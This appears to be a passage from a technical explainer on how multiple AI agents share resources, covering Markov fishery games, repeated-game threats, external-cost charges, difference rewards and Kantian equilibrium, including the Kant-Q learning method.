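The standard form of QRE assumes that agents err independently. Leonidov and colleagues note that if errors depend on one another, the outcome is a correlated equilibrium, in which the probabilities of joint choices can't be calculated from each agent's own probabilities alone. Independence is a reasonable starting point for drivers who misjudge traffic separately, but copies of one model with the same prompt may misjudge a situation in the same way.

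The extreme case is easy to work out. Suppose all agents choose at random, but a single random draw decides for everyone.

| Game | Exact equilibrium | Random, independent | Random, identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear extraction game, payoff per agent | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Pool game, payoff per agent | 8.46 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Interference game, combined payoff | 1 (one agent alone) | 0 | −1 |
| Two-road game, average time (lower is better) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

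In the pool game, shared errors turn a gain over the equilibrium into a large loss, because the total swings between 0 and 120 instead of staying near 60. In the two-road game, everyone ends up on the same road, and the trip takes 1 whichever road it is. In the linear game, the gain remains because the group's earnings depend only on the average amount taken.

Each agent's choice frequencies are the same whether the agents' errors are independent or identical. Testing agents one at a time would therefore give the same estimate of λ in both cases. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record of what the agents choose at the same moment.

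## Resources that regrow or collapse over time

In the pool game, every round starts with a full pool, however much the agents took in the round before. A per-minute request limit resets in the same way. But with a fish stock or a shared budget, today's use determines how much is left tomorrow, so an agent can harm the others both by making the resource worse for them now and by leaving them less to use later.

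### Markov games

A *Markov game* links one period to the next through a *state*, here the size of the stock. In each period, the agents' choices and the current state together determine each agent's payoff and the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. Each agent maximises the sum of its payoffs over time, with a payoff t periods ahead multiplied by βᵗ. The *discount factor* β lies between 0 and 1 and can represent impatience or the probability that there will be another period.

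A Markov strategy is a rule that gives a choice for every state, regardless of how that state came about. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, each agent's rule is a best response to the others' rules from every possible state. As *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction* (2025) points out, if one agent takes too much by mistake, the same rules are still an equilibrium from whatever stock remains. A Markov perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the whole game (Kirk, 2025, *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*), so each agent still ignores any cost that is missing from its own payoff.

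### The Levhari–Mirman fishery

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) gives the standard example. Two agents fish the same stock, and each bases its catch only on the current stock. If they leave an amount L in the water, the next period's stock is L raised to the power α, a number between 0 and 1. Stock is measured in units where an unfished stock settles at 1. An agent that catches c receives a payoff of log c, so a 1% larger catch always adds the same amount. One agent's catch does not affect the value of the other's in the same period, and harms the other only by reducing the later stock.

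The equilibrium has a simple solution, which also works for more than two agents. Let a = αβ. If every agent always takes a fixed share of the stock, then 1% more stock raises an agent's catch by 1% now, by α% next period, by α²% in the period after, and so on. With discounting, the total is 1 + a + a² + …, or 1/(1 − a). Leaving L in the water is therefore worth a/(1 − a) × log L to each agent, plus a constant. An agent chooses c to maximise

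log c + a/(1 − a) × log L,

where every unit it catches lowers L by one. The marginal gain is zero when c = L(1 − a)/a.

With a = 0.9, each agent takes one ninth of what the group leaves, so two agents leave 9/11 of the stock and ten leave 9/19. In general, N agents leave a/(N − (N − 1)a) of the stock, which matches the solution in *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018).

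Under the best joint use, each extra fish left in the water counts N times, once for each agent. The agents together then catch one ninth as much as they leave, so they leave 0.9 of the stock regardless of N. The last two columns of the table show where the stock and the catch settle when β = 0.96 and α = 0.9375, which gives a = 0.9.

| Number of agents | Fraction left in equilibrium | Fraction left under best joint use | Long-run stock in equilibrium | Long-run total catch, relative to best joint use |
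|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.03% |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.90 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Suppose ten agents start from a stock of 1 and follow the jointly optimal plan, in which each catches 0.01. The marginal value to an agent of catching more is then 100 per unit. The smaller stock reduces that agent's later payoffs by 10 per unit and the other nine agents' combined payoffs by 90. An agent that ignores the loss to the others will catch far more than 0.01.

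The catch falls so steeply because a stock with α close to 1 recovers slowly. A similar result appears in another fishery model, in *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022), which constructs a sequence of Nash equilibria in which the total harvest goes to zero as the number of players grows. But Hartwick (1980), in *Intertemporal Common Property Equilibria*, concludes that one can't say in general that competition brings too many boats or too small a stock. In Hartwick's model, the size of the stock affects the cost of fishing and boats can enter and leave, so both competition and cooperation have several equilibria.

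### Plans fixed in advance

Agents that react to the stock have a weaker reason to save. If one of ten agents in the fishery leaves an extra fish, the other nine take 47% of the resulting increase in stock next period and 47% of what remains in each later period.

*Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) studies two agents that instead commit at the start to all their future catches. The other agent's catches then no longer rise with the stock, so an agent that saves a fish keeps the whole benefit. The equilibrium is exactly the best joint use, although each agent still maximises only its own payoff. The agents do better with less information because they would use information about the stock to take what the other had saved.

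Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could use this result by asking agents to submit catch plans and holding them to those plans. No agent would gain by being the only one to break its plan, whereas an agent with an ordinary quota often would. But the proposal works only if the resource is predictable and agents harm one another only through the future stock. In the pool game, where agents immediately lower the value of one another's units, self-interested agents would each submit a plan to take 18.4 units every round.

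### When the stock can run out

The stock in the Levhari–Mirman fishery can become tiny but never disappears, because small stocks grow quickly relative to their size. Amir and Nannerup also examine a resource that grows by the same factor at every size. The formulas for the fractions the agents leave are then the same as before, with a equal to β. Suppose β is 0.9 and whatever the agents leave grows by 20%. Under the best joint use, the stock grows by 8% per period, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. With two agents that react to the stock, it shrinks by 2% per period, and with ten it shrinks by 43%.

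Some resources disappear altogether. A species can die out, and a website can permanently block an address that several agents share if they send too many requests. A state that the game can never leave is called *absorbing*. Depletion is a corner in the state, unlike the earlier corner solutions, which were corners in an agent's choice. An agent at a usage cap still has a marginal gain, and a charge that exceeds it will make the agent use less. Once the stock is zero, the agents have nothing left to choose, so charges and greater patience can only have an effect before the collapse.

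For example, two agents share a stock of 100 units, and each earns 1 for every unit it takes. If they leave at least 50 units, the stock is back at 100 in the next period. If they leave fewer, it dies out. If both agents take 25 units every period, each earns 25/(1 − β) in total. An agent that takes the 75 units the other leaves earns 75 once and nothing afterwards. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium if β is at least 2/3. With N agents, β must be at least N/(N + 1), which is 0.91 for ten agents and 0.98 for fifty. Preserving the stock gives the group a higher total whenever β is above 1/2.

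Another equilibrium exists at every β. If the other agent tries to take all 100 units, holding back can't save the stock, so the best response is to take as much as possible too.

The operator of this system would not discover the risk of collapse through small experiments. If each agent takes 20 units, 60 are left and the stock recovers fully, so taking one more unit harms nobody and the operator would measure no externality. But if each agent takes 25 units, taking one more unit destroys the stock.

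Kirk proves that every Markov perfect equilibrium avoids collapse if the penalty for collapse is large enough and the extracting agent always has a safe option. However, the model has only one extracting agent. With two, as in the example, neither has a safe option once the other tries to take everything.

In Vahmian and Paarporn's game, leaders who share a resource that another population restores face the same difficulty. Each leader sets one permanent extraction rate, so patience doesn't affect the outcome. If the rules keep the leaders from exceeding the breaking point, the resource survives any finite number of them in the equilibrium where all choose the same rate.

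What happens as the number of leaders grows depends on the population that restores the resource. When extraction is close to the limit, every member of that population has to hold back. The condition is therefore whether a member gains by holding back when the resource is nearly gone and everyone else in the population is already doing so. If r is this gain and t is what a member would gain from heavy use when the resource is plentiful, the resource level approaches

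r/(r + t)

as long as r is positive. At this level the two incentives balance. In the paper's examples t is 2.1, so r = 0.8 and r = 0.2 give the levels of 28% and 9% mentioned earlier. If r is zero or negative, the resource shrinks towards nothing as leaders are added. Each leader's own payoff goes to zero in both cases, because more leaders share a limited total.

In the single-population model the paper builds on, however, too strong a reward for restraint makes the resource swing between abundance and near-exhaustion.

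### Threats that support restraint

When the same agents meet repeatedly and remember what happened, the best joint use of a resource can be a Nash equilibrium, so a Nash equilibrium doesn't always involve overuse.

Suppose four agents play the pool game repeatedly, with a full pool each time. Each takes 11.5 units as long as everyone has done so in every earlier round. After any deviation, they all take 18.4 units for ever. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. The best deviation is still to take 28.75 units, for a one-time gain of 7.4. In every later round the agent earns 8.46 instead of 13.2, a loss of 4.8. The deviation doesn't pay if

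4.8 × β/(1 − β) ≥ 7.4,

which requires β to be at least 0.61. With N agents, for N of four or more, the threshold is (N + 1)²/(N² + 6N + 1).

| Number of agents | Units each takes under the agreement | Most profitable deviation | Lowest β that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.5 | 28.75 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 25.3 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 23.5 | 0.93 |

If β is the chance of another round, a threshold of 0.61 means the game lasts 2.6 rounds on average, and 0.93 means 14 rounds. Agents that share a server all day could easily meet this condition, but agents that start up for one task and then shut down would not, unless an operator that stays in business chooses their policy and bears the later losses.

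Agents that are too impatient to sustain the best joint use may still restrain their use partly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on cartels, calculates how much restraint the threat can sustain at each discount factor, using a market game whose payoffs have the same form as the pool game's. In the pool game with β = 0.5, four agents can hold their use to 13.0 units each and get 98% of the best total. Fifty agents can get 32% of the best total, compared with 8% without threats.

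Threats can also sustain cooperation in the fishery. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) analyses agreements in which any breach returns the agents to the equilibrium without memory. For two agents and α = 0.9375, this threat supports the best joint use when β is above about 0.51.

The general result is the *folk theorem*. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable payoffs that are *individually rational*, meaning that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. This is a serious answer to the objection that Nash equilibrium leads to waste. But the agents still give no weight to one another's losses. They hold back because the others would otherwise retaliate, and would stop holding back if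 that threat ended.

### What the threats require

Agents can respond only to deviations they notice. In the pool game, the deviation raises the total from 46 units to 63.25. If every agent can see the exact total, they don't need to know who took more, because grim trigger punishes all agents equally.

Li and colleagues warn that when the total also fluctuates for other reasons, agents using grim trigger may mistake a natural fluctuation for a breach and abandon cooperation permanently. If this happens once in 100 rounds of cooperation, the agreement lasts 100 rounds on average, and each agent then earns 8.46 per round. A milder rule is to respond to an apparent breach by taking 18.4 units for two rounds and then returning to 11.5. Under this rule, the same false alarms lower each agent's average payoff only from 13.2 to 13.1. Without false alarms, two rounds of punishment deter deviations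 if β is at least 0.85. One round is never enough, because the deviator loses 4.8 from the punishment but gains 7.4 from deviating.

Noise also makes it more important to identify who deviated. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extends the theorem to players who see only an imperfect public signal of one another's choices. Its central condition is that there is some set of choices from which one player's deviation never produces the same pattern of signals as another's. If agents see only a noisy total, equal use of the pool fails this condition, because 5 extra units taken by one agent look the same as 5 extra units taken by another. Publishing each key's recorded use would solve the problem, provided that agents can't switch keys.

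An operator that can identify agents may prefer to fine them itself. According to Li and colleagues, the fine times the probability of detection must exceed the gain from deviating. In the pool game, the fine would have to be above 15 if the probability of detection is 50%, and above 149 if it is 5%.

The game must also have no known last round. If the agents know that round 100 is the last, nothing can deter overuse in that round, so all of them take 18.4 units. Their behaviour in round 100 then can't depend on what happened in round 99, so they overuse the pool in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this conclusion can fail in a long finite game, where slight doubt about the other players' payoffs can again support nearly any individually rational outcome.

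Even with a long future, the threat of punishment doesn't deter a deviation that destroys the resource. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) describes two players who can each preserve a growing resource or end the game by liquidating it. The liquidation value in period t is e^(√t). If only one player liquidates, that player gets five times this value and the other gets the value itself. If both liquidate, each gets twice the value. If both preserve, each gets t and the game continues.

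In every equilibrium, both players liquidate in the first period, however patient they are. Each gets 5.4, whereas each would get 10,000 at β = 0.99 if neither ever liquidated. Suppose both expect to liquidate in period 2. Liquidating alone in period 1 yields 13.6, while waiting yields about 9.1, so both liquidate earlier. The same comparison holds in every later period. The game may have no last period, but Seven proves that sufficiently far in the future, liquidating at once is best whatever the other player does, so the argument can start there and work backwards.

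The result depends on the prize eventually becoming much larger than the income from preserving the resource. In the earlier example with 100 units, the prize doesn't grow, and the loss of future income is enough to deter agents with β of at least 2/3.

Agents may also be unwilling to carry out a threat. After a deviation in the pool game, all four agents would be better off forgetting it and returning to 11.5 units. If they expect to do this, the threat no longer deters anyone. Cave therefore also asks which agreements survive when the parties can renegotiate to their mutual benefit.

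When all these conditions hold, the best joint use is only one of many equilibria. Another is to take 18.4 units in every round, regardless of the past. If three agents take 30 units each, the fourth can earn at most 0.025, so the folk theorem allows patient agents to sustain almost any achievable payoffs above that level. They could share the best total equally, or one agent could take 30 units and earn 34.5 while the other three earn 6.1 each. They could also all keep earning less than 1 per round, because each expects even worse punishment if it changes its behaviour.

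## Making agents count their effect on others

Threats of retaliation restrain agents only if the game continues and the other agents can detect overuse. In a single-round game, a designer can restrain agents by changing their payoffs or the question each agent answers when it chooses. Either change can reduce each agent's use in the pool game from 18.4 units to 11.5, the best level for the group.

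### Charging for the external cost

An *external-cost charge*, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, is a price per unit of use equal to the cost that unit puts on others. In the pool game, that cost is 0.8625 at the best joint use. Agents who have no cap and pay t per unit each take 18.4 − 8t units, so a charge of 0.8625 brings each agent's use to exactly 11.5 units.

Before any refund, the charge leaves the agents worse off. Each earns 13.2 from the pool and pays 9.9 of it to the operator, which leaves 3.3, compared with 8.46 when there was no charge. They gain only if the operator returns the money. If it splits the revenue equally, each agent gets back a quarter of what it pays, which lowers the effective charge to 0.65, and use settles at 13.2 units. The operator avoids this by giving each agent a third of what the other three paid, because no agent can then raise its own refund by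 using more.

The charge doesn't have to be exact. Charging half the correct amount raises the group's earnings from 64% to 91% of the best total. A charge also remains effective when more agents arrive. The correct charge for N agents is 1.15(1 − 1/N), which is 0.8625 for four. If the operator keeps that charge when the number of agents doubles to eight, the group still earns 99% of the best total, and with 50 agents it earns 95%. Under the cap of 10 units per agent, the same doubling left the group with only 45%. The charge works better because agents stop when another unit is worth less to them than the charge, which keeps total use from exceeding 57.5 units for any number of agents.

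The operator needs to know who makes the decisions. If one company runs all four agents for their combined payoff, the correct charge is zero, because the company already counts the harm the agents do to one another. Keeping the charge would make it count that harm twice. It would then take 7.2 units per agent, and the group would earn 86% of the best total.

### Paying each agent its contribution

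An operator that trains its own agents can write the external cost into their scores. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the *difference reward*, which is the group's total payoff minus what the total would have been if the agent had done nothing and the others had done the same as before. In the pool game, where the other three agents take Y units, this is

X(2.3 − 0.025X) − Y(2.3 − 0.025Y) = x(2.3 − 0.025X) − 0.025xY.

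The right-hand side is the agent's own payoff minus the loss it causes the others. Its marginal gain is 2.3 − 0.05X, and setting this to zero gives the condition for the best joint use.

This condition depends only on total use, so every division of 46 units among the agents is an equilibrium. Suppose the four agents start at 18.4 units each and adjust one at a time. The other three take 55.2 units, so the first agent to move drops to zero. The second drops to 9.2, and the remaining two have no reason to change. The group earns the full 52.9, but the agents' shares are 0, 10.6, 21.2 and 21.2. With a fixed charge of 0.8625, the only equilibrium is equal use.

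The result is worse when all four agents adjust at once. From 11 units each, they go to 13, 7, 25 and then 0, after which they alternate between 30 and 0. Difference rewards make each agent respond twice as strongly to the others' use as it did in the original game, so the swings grow faster.

Rewarding every agent with the group's total gives the same marginal condition as the difference reward, because the term that the difference reward subtracts doesn't depend on the agent's own choice. The subtraction is there to help agents that learn from their rewards. An agent that takes nothing has a difference reward of zero whatever the others do, while a team score would change with every choice they made. With 50 agents, most of the variation in a team score comes from agents other than the one learning from it.

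This cleaner signal requires calculating what the total would have been without a given agent. The pool game has a formula for that, but a server doesn't. Its operator would have to replay the log without that agent's requests, and also remove any retries that other agents sent only because that agent's traffic had delayed them. Difference rewards don't have to add up to the total when they are used only as training scores. If the operator paid them out, the four agents would receive 13.2 of the 52.9 that the pool yields, and someone would have to decide who gets the rest.

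### Where corrected payoffs still go wrong

Under difference rewards, an equilibrium is a combination of choices where no agent can raise the group's total by changing its own choice alone, though two agents changing together might. In the interference game, the first agent's difference reward is x(1 − 4y). If the second agent uses the channel at a quarter of full intensity, this reward is zero for every x, so the saddle point at (1/4, 1/4) is an equilibrium with a total of 0.25 instead of 1. This equilibrium is fragile, because an agent prefers silence as soon as the other goes slightly above a quarter. When the interference c is 0.75, self-interested agents both use the channel fully, for a total of 0.5. Difference rewards help in this case, because an agent facing a fully active neighbour loses 0.5 for each unit of use and withdraws, which raises the total to 1.

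In the linear extraction game, charges below 0.7 have no effect on exact optimisers, and the full external-cost charge of 2.7 is nearly four times that threshold. Charging only just above the threshold is risky when agents make errors. At a charge of 0.71, exact optimisers take nothing, but agents that follow the logit formula with a precision λ of 1 are almost indifferent, so they choose nearly at random and take 4.9 units on average. At the full charge of 2.7, these agents take 0.16 units on average.

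In the pool game, the charge of 0.8625 works almost as calculated at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, it lowers average use from 16.9 units to 13.0, and the operator would need a charge of about 1.2 to reach 11.5. Average payoffs before subtracting the charge are only slightly lower with the smaller charge (11.3) than with the larger one (11.7). Most of the remaining gap to 13.2 comes from fluctuations in total use, which a higher charge hardly reduces.

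### Asking what everyone should do

The other approach leaves the payoffs unchanged. In *Kantian Equilibrium*, Roemer (2010) proposed that agents ask what would happen if everyone changed in the same way. He took the idea from Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everybody to follow. In the simplest form, called a *simple Kantian equilibrium*, each agent makes the choice it would like all agents to make (Roemer, *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, 2019).

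If all four agents in the pool game take x units, each earns x(2.3 − 0.1x). This is highest when 2.3 − 0.2x = 0, so x = 11.5.

The agent in this calculation still considers only its own payoff. It counts what it would lose if the other three also took an extra unit, not what its own extra unit does to them. At 11.5 units that loss is 3 × 0.025 × 11.5 = 0.8625, which equals the external cost of its own extra unit. The two amounts match because the agents are alike, so the others' extra units would harm it as much as its own extra unit harms them.

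Roemer notes that in a symmetric game, agents who each maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs can reach the same outcome as Kantian agents, but he doubts that people who cooperate actually calculate that sum. For a programmer, the choice is mostly practical, because the Kantian calculation needs only the agent's own payoff and the number of agents, while the sum needs everyone's payoffs. Charging Kantian agents for their effect on others is a mistake, because it corrects for that effect twice. With a charge of 0.8625, they take 7.2 units each, the same overcorrection as when one company runs all four agents and pays the charge.

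Kantian agents do poorly when the best outcome requires them to act differently from each other. In the interference game, two agents who both use the channel at intensity x each earn x(1 − 2x), which is highest at x = 1/4. Kantian agents therefore choose this saddle point and earn 1/8 each, although they would average 1/2 each by taking turns.

Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, gives an example from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty agents may each submit their name for a prize, and an agent wins only if it is the only one to submit. If all of them submit or none do, nobody wins. The best rule for all of them to follow is to submit with probability 1/20, which produces a winner 38% of the time. Assigning the prize to one agent at random would award it every time.

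Ties cause a similar problem. Suppose four agents must all pick the same one of three equally good servers to get anything done. All three servers are Kantian choices, but if each agent picks one at random, they all agree only once in 27 attempts on average. Istrate proves that in a broad class of symmetric games with k agents and r equally good choices, the largest possible loss is a factor of r^(k−1), which is 27 in this example. He also proves that finding the best common random rule is NP-hard even for two players, which means no known method can find it quickly in every case. For games where agents should take different roles, he suggests letting them share a random signal, such as a coin toss that decides who goes first.

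### Scaling everyone's use

Agents with different workloads will rarely agree on one amount for everyone to take. For such cases, Roemer defines a *multiplicative Kantian equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no agent would like to multiply everyone's use by the same factor. An agent that wants to use 5% more must consider whether it would be better off if all the others also used 5% more.

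In the pool game, if everyone's use is multiplied by r, an agent using x of a total X gets rx(2.3 − 0.025rX). This is highest at r = 1 only if x(2.3 − 0.05X) = 0. So any agent that uses the pool prefers r = 1 to every other factor exactly when the total is 46, however the agents divide it.

Kordonis (2016), in *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, objects that the concept depends on the status quo, and the pool game shows this. If the agents now take 30, 15, 10 and 5 units, all four would like to scale down by the same 23%, to 23, 11.5, 7.7 and 3.8, so the heaviest user stays the heaviest. Private costs can provide a better basis for the division. If each agent also bears a cost that rises with the square of its use, an agent whose cost rises half as fast takes twice as much, and this division also maximises the sum of payoffs.

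Roemer proves that a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium is Pareto efficient if every agent uses something and either more use by anyone harms everyone else or more use by anyone helps everyone else. For harmful effects, suppose some other combination of choices made one agent better off and nobody worse off. Divide each agent's use in the new combination by its use in the equilibrium, and call the smallest of these ratios r. If the whole equilibrium were scaled by r, an agent with that ratio would use the same amount as in the new combination, and none of the others would use more. If any of them used less, this agent would be strictly better off than in the new combination, and hence better off than in the equilibrium. It would therefore have wanted to scale everyone's use by r, which contradicts the definition of the equilibrium. If none of them used less, the new combination is just a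 scaled version of the equilibrium, and whoever gained from it would have wanted that scaling, which is the same contradiction.

In a fishery where everyone keeps their own catch, Roemer gets the stronger result that no way of redistributing the fish, however complex, could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

Which Kantian question leads to an efficient outcome depends on how the group shares its output. Roemer compares the fishery with a group of hunters who split their catch equally, so each is tempted to nap while the others work. The additive question fixes this, but the scaled one doesn't, so a hunter who wants to sleep two more hours should ask whether everyone should sleep two more hours. Roemer shows that a Kantian question can produce efficient outcomes only when people keep what they take, when they divide the output equally, or when they use one of a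 family of rules in between. He considers the simple version a natural way for people to think, but not the scaled or additive versions, which he offers as advice a planner might give.

### Zero always passes

The proof divides by each agent's use, so it doesn't apply to agents that use nothing. If all four agents use nothing, multiplying their use by any factor still gives zero, so no agent can gain from such a change. Zero use is therefore a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, although each agent earns 0 instead of 13.2. Roemer acknowledges the exception in a footnote.

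A single newcomer that starts at zero also stays there, since scaling its use by any factor still gives it nothing. In the linear extraction game, zero use by all also passes the test and is the best outcome, so passing at zero doesn't show whether an outcome is good or bad. A designer can avoid this problem in the pool game by using the additive question. An agent at zero would gain if everyone took one unit more, and the only combination that passes is 11.5 units each.

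*Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on the starting point from which requests are counted. The starting point matters because multiplication leaves zero fixed, wherever the scale puts it. Counting requests in thousands doesn't change the outcome, because every factor has the same effect as before.

Their model has two agents that contribute to a shared good. Suppose each unit contributed is worth 1 to each agent, and contributing x costs the contributor x²/2. A Nash optimiser contributes 1 whatever the other does, so two of them earn 1.5 each. Their combined earnings are highest when each contributes 2 and earns 2. A Kantian that scales contributions from zero contributes 1.62 when paired with a Nash optimiser. It earns 1.31, less than either agent earns in a pair of Nash optimisers, while its partner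 earns 2.12.

The Kantian can instead count only the part of a contribution above 1, the Nash level. The Nash optimiser contributes zero on this scale, so scaling doesn't change its contribution. The Kantian therefore considers only whether it would gain by changing its own contribution, and it contributes 1 as well. Both earn 1.5, and neither is exploited. Two Kantians can still contribute 2 each, but they can also stay at 1 each, because scaling zero changes nothing. Sloev and Lianos assume that they pick the better of the two. If they stay at 1, they still get the Nash outcome, whereas on the original scale they could get stuck contributing nothing.

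This protection depends on the Nash optimiser having the same best choice whatever the others do. In the pool game, the optimiser takes more when the others take less, so its position moves away from zero as soon as the Kantians hold back.

In *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026), the same two economists go further by moving the starting point separately for each agent. They prove that, if payoffs are suitably concave, minimum levels of use or contribution can turn any Pareto-efficient outcome in which everyone is active into a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. In the contribution game, minimums of 0.5 and 2.5 lead to contributions of 1.5 and 3. This outcome is efficient, but the first agent earns 3.4 and the second earns 0, far below the 1.5 it would earn if both agents were Nash optimisers. The paper presents the choice of minimums as a way to separate efficiency from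 fairness, since a planner can choose the outcome it considers just. Someone with other aims could also use the minimums, and the model doesn't cover how agents would agree on them.

### When agents are unequal

Even agents that trust one another may refuse to switch to Kantian choice. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, study two agents with different budgets that each divide their money between a shared fund and themselves. An agent's payoff is the logarithm of the product of the fund and the amount it keeps, so a larger product means a higher payoff.

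With budgets of 10 and 14, the outcomes are as follows.

| | Shared fund | Kept by the poorer agent | Kept by the richer agent | Product for the poorer agent | Product for the richer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Kantian, scaling contributions | 12 | 5 | 7 | 60 | 84 |
| Kantian, scaling what each keeps (equal split) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 72 | 72 |

When the agents scale their contributions, each gives half its budget, and the poorer one is worse off than in the Nash equilibrium. Sloev and Lianos prove that this happens whenever the richer agent's budget is more than 1.25 times the poorer agent's. If the richer agent first gives 1 to the poorer one, the Nash outcome stays the same, but Kantian contributions now give products of 66 and 78, so both agents gain from cooperating.

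The agents also disagree about what to scale. The richer one prefers to scale contributions and the poorer one prefers to scale what each keeps, although the two descriptions cover the same choices. If they scale what each keeps, any division in which they keep a total of 12 passes the Kantian test, so they still have to bargain over the split. The paper proves these results only for two agents with this payoff. But fleets of AI agents with unequal quotas would also have to choose what to scale, since "everyone cuts requests by 10%" and "everyone cuts idle capacity by 10%" are different rules.

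### Facing agents that optimise alone

An obvious weakness of Kantian choice is that a Kantian agent gains by abandoning it. An example is the pool game when some agents always take 11.5 units and the rest play their best responses.

| Kantian agents | Each Kantian earns | Units each Nash optimiser takes | Each Nash optimiser earns | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.2 | – | – | 100% |
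| 3 | 8.27 | 28.75 | 20.7 | 86% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 23 | 13.2 | 75% |
| 1 | 5.8 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 68% |
| 0 | – | 18.4 | 8.46 | 64% |

Three Kantian agents facing one Nash optimiser earn only slightly less than if all four optimised individually, whereas a lone Kantian among Nash optimisers loses about a third of its payoff. The objection is therefore weaker for a developer who controls three of the four agents. If that developer instead chose all three agents' actions to maximise their combined payoff, given the fourth agent's action, each would earn 8.0.

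Agents that use the multiplicative version do worse, because they take less when the Nash optimiser takes more. Their equilibrium condition holds only when the total is 46. If the Nash optimiser takes its limit of 30, they cut back to a combined 16 and earn 6.1 each, while it earns 34.5. The group still earns the full 52.9.

Roemer describes people who cooperate only if a large enough share of the others do, and the same threshold would protect an AI agent. If the three Kantians switch to best responses when they see the fourth overuse the pool, all four end up at 18.4 units. The Kantians gain 0.2 each, and the intruder's payoff falls from 20.7 to 8.46. This works like the threats in repeated games and also requires agents to observe what others take. But if every agent insists on full cooperation from the rest, a single agent that fails to cooperate ends cooperation for all of them.

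Agents could also be partly Kantian, which in Kordonis's model means that each agent imagines a fraction α of the others will copy it. In his fishing game with a very large number of players, the Nash level of effort is 1/3, the best joint level is 1/4, and partial Kantians choose 1/(3 + α). At α = 0.5 they choose 0.286, while the altruists he compares them with choose 0.3. Kordonis concludes that Kantian cooperation is more effective than altruism, but the difference comes from how much altruism he assigns to α = 0.5. His altruists at that value give other players' payoffs only a third of the weight they give their own. If they gave them half the weight, they would also choose 0.286.

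In the pool game, agents that count only half the harm they do to others take 14.2 units each, and the group still earns 95% of the best total.

*Berge equilibrium*, named after the mathematician Claude Berge, is the extreme case of concern for others. Each agent's payoff is as high as the other agents could make it, given that agent's own choice. In the linear extraction game, everyone takes nothing, which is the best outcome. In the pool game, the others help an active agent most by leaving the pool, so at most one agent uses it. If that agent takes 30 units, it earns 46.5 and the other three get nothing. It is also a Berge equilibrium for no agent to use the pool.

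### Kant-Q

Most learning programs have no way to work out what would happen if every agent changed its behaviour in the same way, as Kantian reasoning requires. In *Q-learning*, a standard method, a program keeps a score for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the score of the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted score of the best action in the next state. When several Q-learners share a resource, each treats the others as part of the environment, which keeps changing as the others learn.

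*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) redefines each score in an agent's table as the value of everyone taking a given action. On each step, an agent receives its own reward and one bit indicating whether all agents took the same action. It updates its table only if they did. What the others are learning therefore affects how often an agent updates, but not what it learns from each update. The paper proves that, in games with interchangeable agents, every agent's table converges to the same values and the best actions in the table form a simple Kantian equilibrium. If the best common action is unique in every state, the agents eventually all choose it.

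The difficulty is getting the agents to take the same action often enough. With *shared exploration*, they start from the same random seed, so during training they all try the same random action at every step, whereas with independent exploration each agent makes its own random choices.

The main test is a simulated fishery. The lake holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent, and each month every agent requests one of eight catch sizes between 0 and 50 tons. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity, but the fishery collapses permanently if less than one ton per agent is left. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons over the 12-month test.

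| Learning method | Months survived, 5 agents | Tons per agent, 5 agents | Months survived, 200 agents | Tons per agent, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Independent Q-learners | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Q-learners paid the team's average, 10% random actions | 12 | 113 | 1 | 20 |
| Q-learners paid the team's average, 50% random actions | 12 | 2 | 5.4 | 48 |

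Independent Q-learners empty the lake in the first month. Kant-Q with shared exploration reaches the highest sustainable catch with any number of agents, and every agent gets the same amount.

Without the shared seed, Kant-Q fails because its agents almost never choose the same catch. Half of each agent's actions in training are random, so it tries any given catch that it doesn't currently favour about once every 16 steps. Five agents all try the same one together about once in a million steps, and training lasts a million steps. The convergence proof still holds, but convergence would take too long to be practical.

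The team-paid agents show how a corrected payoff can fail in practice. With five agents and few random actions, they nearly reach the best total, although they divide it unequally. With 200 agents, the fish stock collapses in the first month, as one would expect if each agent's effect is hard to detect in the team's average. The catch of 2 tons probably has another cause. A random catch averages 21 tons, so when half of all actions are random, they alone take as much from a full lake as it can replace. The agents then do best by taking almost nothing with their other actions. They learn this and keep doing it after training, when the random catches have stopped.

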